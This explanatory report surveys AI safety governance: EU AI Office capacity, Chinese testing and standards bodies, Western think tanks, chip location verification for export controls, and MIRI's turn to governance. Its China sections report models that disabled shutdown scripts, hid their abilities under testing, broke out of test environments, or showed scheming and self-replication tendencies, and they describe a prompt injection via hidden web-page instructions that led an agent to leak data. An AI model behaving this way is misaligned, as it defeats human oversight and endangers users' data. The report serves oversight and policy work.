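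The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. The Office reported on its enforcement and explained where it needed scientific advice. Members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation and effects on society, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could also propose other subjects. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel had helped with an urgent case but was still deciding on its regular work.

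### Is the Office too small?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the Office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. In autumn 2026, he said enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030. It predicts that with so few staff the Office will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

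The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to run and document their own evaluations, so the Office does not have to test every model itself and its staff can concentrate on cases where something looks wrong. The Office can also ask the panel for advice and hire evaluators when it needs more people or rare expertise, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

The panel's 60 members have other jobs, so it adds much less labour than its size suggests. If each member gave one day a month, together they would do about as much work as three full-time staff. They are more useful for spotting a bad question, suggesting a method or lending authority to a decision than for running tests.

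Hired evaluators could add far more, since a contractor can put a whole team on one model for weeks. But the Office's own staff would still have to decide what to test, specify the access needed, check the contractor's independence and defend the results against the company's experts. Contractors also can't easily replace staff who follow the same companies for years and notice when a company's answer has changed.

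In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. A few dozen people can read the companies' answers and find some of the contradictions, but verifying the answers would mean repeating tests and inspecting systems, possibly at several companies at once. The present safety unit is probably too small for that, even with outside help.

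## Who does technical AI governance work in China, and how close is it to the state?

Most organizations that do technical AI governance work in China belong to the state or depend on its support. Research institutes and state-backed laboratories test models, a national committee writes technical standards, and a network based at Tsinghua University represents China abroad. None of them can fine a company or block a product. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, has much more power over companies, so researchers who want to change what companies do usually have to influence the documents that the CAC uses.

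### The main bodies

| Body | Tie to the state | Tests models? | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network launched "with government support" | No | English website; a joint initiative in Chinese and English |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Risk framework and test reports in English |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry, MIIT | Yes | Test methods and anonymous results |
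| TC260 | National standards committee that works under the CAC | No, but writes requirements for tests | Safety framework in Chinese and English; national standards |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Yes | Research and evaluations |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing | Yes | Benchmarks and security tools |
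| Tsinghua University | Public university | Mainly does research and policy work | Technical and policy papers, many in English |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Yes | English newsletter, annual report and risk monitoring |

It is easier to find out what these bodies study than how much funding they get or who formally appoints their leaders. CAICT is part of a ministry, which presumably controls both its funding and its appointments. At universities, the Party influences research through senior appointments. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), explains that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. But academics also advise senior leaders, so their ideas reach the state too.

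The same people often work for several of these bodies. Zeng Yi directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national AI governance committee. In February 2026 his team published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks. Of the 20 authors affiliated with the Beijing institute, 17 also listed a laboratory at the Academy. The institute may therefore consist largely of an existing research group with a second affiliation.

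Concordia AI is outside the state but works closely with bodies inside it. It helped Shanghai AI Laboratory write its risk framework and held a workshop with two Tsinghua institutes on preparing for AI crises. It also works with industry. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., November 2026) has five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai, a developer that grew out of Tsinghua research. Concordia tests models for a public monitoring platform, so writing guidance with a developer creates a possible conflict of interest.

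Concordia's newsletter is one of the fullest English accounts of what the Chinese bodies do. Foreign readers therefore get much of their information about Chinese AI safety from an organisation that works with many of the people it writes about.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their framework in 2025. It analyses each risk in three parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For a cyber-attack, these might be an agent with access to a company's network, a criminal who gives it instructions, and the model's skill at finding software flaws. A developer could reduce the risk by restricting network access, even if the model's skill stayed the same.

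For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at the level the laboratory considers intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use. A model between the two lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

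*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied these thresholds to recent models in seven risk areas, and no model crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Part of the February 2026 update? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | All models green | Yes, with more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models | No |
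| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Yes, including models persuading other models |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green | Yes, with a focus on agents that expand their own memory and tools |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between AI systems | No headline result | No |

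The biological result is the least reassuring, because the laboratory said it needed more detailed work before drawing a firmer conclusion. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* leaves out biological risks. It adds tests of safeguards, which the earlier report covered less, so it gives developers some help with reducing risks as well as measuring them.

A clean result from July 2025 is also poor evidence about models released a year later. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was not. Concordia uses its own scale, so its threshold is not the same as the laboratory's yellow or red line.

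Shanghai AI Laboratory chose the lines itself and cannot make a company suspend anything. Its reports are still useful because Chinese developers publish little of this kind. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't release the results, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an article from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

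### What CAICT tests

CAICT is closer to government and has tested a narrower set of risks. Its AI Safety Benchmark, launched in 2024, originally covered harmful content, attacks on safeguards and the safety of applications. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks such as deception and loss of control, risks in industries such as energy and finance, and risks from agents.

It has not tested all of these yet. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT's published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, less than CAICT had promised in its 2024 framework. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new list. Results from early 2026 showed that agents running on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

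CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but customers can't use the results to choose a safer product, and companies with bad scores face little public pressure to improve. CAICT's shared methods are therefore likely to be a more important contribution than its results, especially since its staff also help write national standards.

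### TC260's safety framework

TC260 is formally a committee of China's national standards administration, but the CAC guides its work on AI. TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes and companies among the drafters, along with two bodies connected with internet regulation, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. Earlier versions had similar backing. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

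TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, application risks come from how people use AI, and derivative risks are wider effects on society, including a possible loss of human control. The framework proposes technical measures for each class and gives separate guidance to developers, operators and users. It grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, so an agent that controls a city's power supply would presumably rank above an app that recommends films.

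Much of the new material concerns agents and control. TC260 describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they recognised they were being tested, or broke out of test environments and entered real systems to get better scores. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people may fail to predict or control. AISI's directors raised a similar concern with the British Prime Minister two months later.

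The framework covers much more than model safety. It names innovation as the first priority and lists other countries' export controls as a supply chain risk. It also treats illegal content as a failure of a model's safeguards, and Chinese content law includes political censorship. An engineer in London might agree with most of the section on agents but find other parts closer to trade policy or information control.

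### How a document becomes a requirement

The framework is not binding. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia AI researcher Ng describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. A technical idea may have to pass through several layers before a company must act on it.

TC260 publishes a general framework, then a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and working groups draft the individual standards. The first framework came out in 2024 and the matching plan, the AI Safety Standards System, in January 2025. Even a nominally voluntary standard has force, because regulators can use it to judge whether a company has met a legal duty.

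For example, a 2023 regulation on generative AI requires chatbot providers to carry out security assessments, which focus mainly on politically sensitive content. In 2024 TC260 published the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which set numerical thresholds for companies. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

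A model tested on 500 forbidden and 500 permitted questions can answer at most 25 of the forbidden ones and refuse at most 25 of the permitted ones. The limit on refusals prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. Companies used such assessments when they filed their services with the CAC, and TC260 developed the requirements into a national standard in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that China's first national standards on AI security address current harms, not frontier risks.

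Sometimes the regulation and the standard develop together. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a binding regulation on AI companions and similar services, which took effect on 15 July, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Also in April, TC260 listed the security of human-like AI services among its priorities for new standards. A company that offers AI companions therefore has good reason to follow the drafting, even if nobody formally requires it to adopt the standard.

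The process can move faster when there is an obvious problem. The AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On 5 February, MIIT warned of security risks through its vulnerability database. In March, the national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, described how hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance produced a tool for checking the agent's security, and CAICT and two universities found and patched a flaw. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely. Researchers close to government could thus contribute to official guidance within a few months.

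Researchers also gained a more formal role that spring. On 20 March TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9, and chose Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, to chair it. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT and CAICT, as well as a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, and over 350 people from more than 200 organisations attended its meeting, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

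This gives Shanghai AI Laboratory a much better route to policy than its own reports do. If Zhou can get a yellow line written into a national standard, companies may have to test for it. But he shares the leadership with people from the police and security agencies, who have their own priorities. TC260 listed agents, safety guardrails and data protection among its topics for 2026, but no separate standard for catastrophic risk.

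### Whose safety?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a researcher worried about losing control of a model can easily support the same policy as an official worried about losing control of public opinion.

Lee argues that the second concern has much more powerful backers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on six types of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could cause unrest. MIIT and the state planning commission, meanwhile, want companies and the public to adopt AI quickly. The government aims for use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Researchers who study catastrophic risks have far less authority than either the security or the industrial ministries.

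Companies respond to these pressures. A developer whose model produces forbidden political content could lose its business, but no Chinese regulator yet penalises developers for crossing Shanghai AI Laboratory's lines. China Media Project's *how china sees ai safety* (2025) argues that the Party's aims seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. That is a fair warning about what researchers can study or say, but their measurements can still be useful. A test of whether a model can copy itself gives much the same information whoever pays for it, if the testers publish enough of the method for others to repeat it.

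State-affiliated researchers don't all rank the risks the same way. In a report described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, the risk had a prominent place in TC260's framework. Incidents at American companies probably helped change opinions, since version 3.0 of the framework describes similar behaviour.

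### Is the association a coordinator or a diplomatic front?

CnAISDA debuted at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. In the months before, groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed to become China's safety institute, and several websites claimed to represent one. CnAISDA is a network, so the government did not have to choose between the groups. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID, another institute under MIIT. CCID has little experience in AI safety, so Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry.

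The association appears to have still existed in 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American AI safety nonprofit MIRI, cites the association's website as of 1 April. In June, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) listed it among the Chinese bodies with an interest in frontier AI.

Some evidence suggests that the association really does coordinate research. Several members test models, and its leading figures have taken catastrophic risks seriously for years. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The initiative that the association presented in Paris called for early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks and for countries to share safety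 research. In July 2025, the association hosted the first main session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Singer and colleagues think the group may also have influenced China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official account included a call for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The timing is consistent with the group's influence, but experts such as Xue were advising the government long before they had an association, so it is hard to credit the group itself.

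There is more direct evidence that the association is a diplomatic front. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were both at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English, which is odd for a body meant to coordinate Chinese laboratories. In its name, "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the launch as an attempt to gain a place among the national institutes, whose international network had left China out.

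Events in 2026 make the diplomatic interpretation more convincing. Two members of the association, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, now help lead WG9, where they can coordinate technical work with the regulator's support. They did not need the association for this. The association still gives foreign researchers a recognised group of experts to contact, but its individual members produce the research.

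Even its diplomatic role has competition. In July 2026, governments signed an agreement on a global AI organisation that China had proposed (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). TC260's latest framework names that organisation as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety. China and the United States also agreed in September to continue an official dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

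The dialogue will need people who understand the tests and people who can make companies act on the results. Asia Society found that neither government had put both groups in one institution, and that Beijing still had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. American restrictions also make contact harder, because BAAI is on the US Entity List, which limits exports to the organisations named on it. American testers could still compare methods with Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, but any agreement that bound Chinese developers would need the CAC or another powerful ministry.

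## How do think tanks such as RAND and GovAI organise technical work?

RAND and GovAI both do technical AI research for policymakers, but they are organised differently. RAND is a large American research contractor with close ties to the military, and AI is one of many subjects it studies. GovAI specialises in AI and has about 40 staff. It relies on grants and trains people who go on to work for governments, AI companies and other think tanks. Donors also support much of the work at RAND's AI centre, so its funding is more like GovAI's than like that of the rest of RAND.

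### RAND and its AI centre

RAND is a nonprofit that grew out of a US Air Force project in the 1940s. In the mid-2020s it had well over 1,500 employees and took in several hundred million dollars a year, largely from the American government. Some of this money pays for federally funded research and development centres, which RAND runs for the Air Force and the Army, among others. A federal agency sponsors such a centre for years at a time to do research that neither the agency's own staff nor an ordinary contractor could do as well. The sponsor can share secret or commercially sensitive information with the centre. In return, the centre must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts.

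RAND needs many people with security clearances, and some come from government. Kyle Kilian, an AI security analyst at RAND, spent 15 years in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. RAND has advertised a technical AI policy job at $88,000 to $145,200, with a Secret clearance listed. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) offered $110,900 to $183,300. Both jobs were for fixed terms, and they paid well below what AI companies offer but more than the EU AI Office.

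RAND's main technical AI group is the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND created it in November 2025 by merging a centre for technology and security with one for biological risks. CAST studies how to protect advanced models from theft, how much computing power and electricity they need, and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. It works on the last question with METR through a joint project called Canary. CAST is also building "AI analysts" to do some of its research. According to a RAND job advert, two teams with more than 15 researchers work on AI security.

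RAND describes much of CAST's research as independently initiated and supported by donors, so RAND's government contracts explain its contacts and its staff with security clearances better than its AI agenda. Reviewers from outside a project check RAND's reports before release. Jim Mitre, who used to run the division that contains CAST, became chief research officer in January 2026. According to RAND (2026), he sets priorities for its American research and upholds its standards for quality and independence.

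### GovAI

GovAI began at the University of Oxford about ten years ago and left in 2021. It moved to London in April 2025 and has since been building up an office in Washington. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. It planned to expand the team by another 25–50% in 2026, to about 21 to 26 people.

| | RAND | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
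| Size | Well over 1,500 staff; more than 15 researchers in CAST's AI security teams | 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, including visitors |
| Main income | Government contracts; donors support much of CAST's work | Philanthropic grants and donations |
| AI agenda | Model security, compute, energy, biological risks, policy design | Company safety practices, threat modelling, US policy, economic effects |
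| Access to secret information | Yes, for cleared staff on suitable projects | None as an organisation |
| Training | Fixed-term posts and a graduate school | Three-month fellowships, one-year posts, a part-time course |

GovAI does less laboratory or engineering work than AISI. Much of its technical research turns other people's measurements into something a government can use. For example, AI companies test whether their models could help with biological weapons, but a minister can't tell from a test score how serious the risk is. In a December 2025 report, GovAI's Luca Righetti tried to convert such scores into estimates of risk.

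Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. Using past cases and forecasts, he estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085), so the estimate depends heavily on how deadly the virus is, as well as on what AI can do. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain.

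GovAI has also done more conceptual technical work, such as proposing "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside an AI agent that control how it interacts with the world. One example is a login protocol that shows which person is responsible for the agent's purchases.

### IAPS and CSET

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which produced the early classification of national institutes, concentrates on a few practical subjects. One is enforcing export controls on AI chips, and its papers on this are detailed enough for an official to start work.

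The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington. Jason Matheny, a former intelligence research official, founded it in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. CSET is known for collecting data on technology policy. AGORA, its public tracker of AI laws, has an entry on the main American chip-tracking bill, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). The entry's summary is machine-written and carries a warning that no editor has reviewed it. Machine-written summaries let CSET cover a lot of legislation with little work, but a careful reader would still need to check the bill.

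### Who chooses the topic

A government client usually commissions research because it has a decision to make. It agrees the question, deadline and budget with the think tank, and may prefer a private briefing to a long report. The work is likely to arrive in time to inform the decision, and the client is likely to read it. But the client may not ask awkward questions, and the findings may never be made public.

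A donor can give researchers more freedom. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a $2.8 million grant from Open Philanthropy for research and training, and names no report that GovAI had to write. With flexible money, GovAI's threat-modelling team could spend much of 2025 developing its methods and leave several studies to publish in 2026, including ones on attacks on the power grid and new kinds of computer worm. Developing methods first is sensible for a new subject, although an official who needed the power grid study in 2025 would have had to wait.

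Researchers also choose topics themselves. GovAI's seasonal fellows pick their own projects, with supervision, and have three months to finish, which is enough for a short paper or a survey of options but not for most experiments with human participants. Research Scholars get a year.

In practice these routes mix. GovAI receives more and more requests for advice from companies and governments, and it warns that its researchers' priorities may change substantially during a year. Bruna Avellar did part of her work on chip exports during an IAPS fellowship. She and Erich Grunewald limited their paper to methods that could work within about a year, and listed the steps for each and who would carry them out. This makes the paper useful to officials, but it leaves out better methods that would need new chips.

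### From timing signals to the Chip Security Act

Smugglers get round American export controls by buying AI chips legally in other countries and sending them on to China. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reported a preliminary CNAS figure of 100,000 but noted that the true number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues listed locating chips as an open problem, since nobody could tell where a chip was once it had left the country.

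Think tanks have looked for technical ways to govern AI chips. A RAND working paper suggested hardware that could slow the connections between chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* then compared three ways to locate chips.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip works out its own position, for example by GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Anyone can fake a GPS signal for about $200, and real signals may not reach a data centre |
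| The chip reports nearby phone masts or wifi | 50 to 500 metres | The networks are insecure, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
| Servers in known places time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | It is imprecise and needs a network of secure servers |

IAPS preferred the least precise method for locating chips, because it is the hardest to fake and export controls mainly depend on which country a chip is in. If a buyer says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur but it is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, a signal sent from Kuala Lumpur would need nearly 17 milliseconds for the round trip at the speed of light, and about 25 in ordinary optical fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out Shenzhen.

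A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, because an honest owner may have a bad connection, so the servers have to be near the data centres. Officials could get narrower estimates of a chip's location by assuming normal internet speeds, but a smuggler with a private fibre line would beat those speeds and make the chip look closer than it was.

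The chip signs each reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and got up to 100% accuracy in small tests. No version of the method works while a chip sits in a warehouse, because the chip has to be switched on and connected.

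The method is cheap, though somewhat more expensive than it first appeared. In 2024 IAPS estimated that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a similar figure for the chip software alone and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers, which matches 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, could easily afford it.

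Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the timing method had by then been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server" among the acceptable methods. A ping is a short message that the server times. IAPS had already called these servers "landmarks", so its work may have reached the drafters. The shared word is weak evidence by itself, because computer scientists had used it for years in research on locating internet devices.

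Industry groups fought the bill, calling its tracking requirements burdensome and asking for a review of whether the technology worked. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing. Foster's account is believable, since Nvidia had already confirmed it was developing software based on the same idea. IAPS seems to have been right that the method was feasible.

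A criminal case helped the bill advance. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers, which shows why a visit to a data centre may not be enough. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

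In July, senators moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last important obstacle in Congress. He agreed on 3 December to include all three measures, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress had not passed the package by 4 December. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

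Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, the government may not use the method that IAPS recommended. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some form of security for exported chips. The department could choose inspections instead of timed signals. Rehman also argues that inspections should be random, because the "periodic" ones the text calls for give smugglers time to prepare.

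Supporters have also made some exaggerated claims. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from CAIS Action Fund, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill does not require them.

The think tanks' main contribution was to show lawmakers a cheap method that seemed to work. IAPS did most of this work for location checks, and CNAS helped to show how much smuggling there was. The Super Micro case and a security scandal around Nvidia's chief executive in November probably affected the timing of the bill's progress more than the think tanks did. Nvidia may also act before any law takes effect. On 30 November, it said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American audits.

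### Fellowships and moves into government

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024. Its annual report gives both 74 and 81 as the number of fellows, but either figure means GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applications. It held its first American fellowship in October 2025 and planned for about 100 fellows in 2026.

About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance, whether in government, at a company or at a think tank, a year after they finish. If the 81 fellows of 2025 do as well, about 49 of them will have such jobs, which is more than the number of people in the EU AI Office's safety unit. It is hard to know how much the fellowship contributes to this, because people who win such competitive places would often have found good jobs anyway. Recent fellows and scholars have gone to AISI, the US Senate,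 Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

GovAI also lends staff to governments. In 2025 some worked at DSIT, the ministry that contains AISI, and two worked at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Short loans let a ministry get expertise without slow recruitment. The researchers learn what officials need, which should make their later research more useful.

The same small group may end up giving advice, receiving it and checking the results. In 2025 GovAI's research director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice while his colleagues advised AI companies on their safety frameworks. GovAI's board at the start of 2026 included Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel. Officials who ask several of these experts for advice may be getting fewer independent opinions than they think. These overlaps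 are not improper in themselves, and few people know the subject well enough to do such jobs.

Donors can make the problem worse when they pay for people who work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that one donor with strong views on AI could indirectly choose who drafted the rules. Congress has long used fellows from scientific societies in much the same way, and many offices can't afford their own specialists.

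### The dispute over RAND and Open Philanthropy

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, had become RAND's chief executive in 2022 after working in the Biden White House. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics said the order's reporting rules for powerful models reflected Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophic risks, and that this focus drew attention away from existing harms such as discrimination.

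RAND confirmed that its staff had been involved in the order. It said that advising policymakers was part of its job and that funders had no influence on its findings or recommendations. There was no public evidence that Open Philanthropy had asked for any part of the order. Matheny's experience in government would also explain why officials turned to RAND.

RAND's answer did not fully address the criticism. A donor who plays no part in writing a report can still decide which subjects have 15 researchers and which have none. When officials need help quickly, they will probably go to whoever has already done the work. This kind of influence doesn't depend on Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

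Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, remains a very important funder in the field. GovAI names it as one of three large funders, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Its June 2025 grant alone equalled 24% of GovAI's spending that year, and it had also given GovAI money in May. RAND as a whole could survive without such grants because it has government contracts, but CAST would probably have to shrink. A change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could therefore affect several organisations at once.

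The donors also have links to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. GovAI studies how companies such as Anthropic manage risk, so its readers have reason to ask about its donors' investments as well as their opinions.

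## Why have alignment research nonprofits set up governance teams?

Nonprofits that began with alignment research have started working on governance in two ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided that nobody was likely to learn how to control very capable AI in time, so it set up a team to work out how governments could stop companies from building such AI. METR and Apollo Research started by testing models, then began writing about what companies and governments should do with the results.

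### How MIRI lost hope in alignment research

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. It started a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, much of it private, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

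MIRI changed its strategy again after its leaders lost more of their hope in alignment research, partly because GPT-4 was better than some of them had expected (MIRI, 2024). The public and politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than they had predicted. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum in November 2023, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. In his *Written statement* to the forum, Bourgon (2023) still said that MIRI studied the technical problems of making AI safe, although he announced the new strategy as its chief executive soon afterwards.

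MIRI advocated a ban even though it thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", because it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

Lisa Thiergart founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024, according to MIRI's staff page. She had disagreed with part of MIRI's new strategy, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote. She thought that MIRI's real advantage was research and that it should aim its technical work at safety standards, scientific advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. She expected this to achieve more than a push for major regulation in the next one to three years. The team does much of what she asked for, but MIRI still ranked policy and communications above research, and she no longer leads the team.

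MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was parting ways with the mathematicians on its Agent Foundations team. It had considered giving the team a new focus or turning it into a separately funded group. MIRI now supports only a small amount of alignment research.

### The case for an off switch

In May 2025 the governance team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda with about 400 questions. It starts from the belief that AI will surpass people at every important task within years or decades. Developers can't inspect a model's goals or reliably shape them, and competition discourages them from slowing down. Barnett and Scher therefore want a worldwide halt to frontier development until researchers have solved these problems, which could take decades.

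Governments weren't willing to do this in 2025, so the agenda's immediate request is only that they build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical equipment they would need to stop dangerous projects if they ever decided to. Barnett and Scher compare this with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

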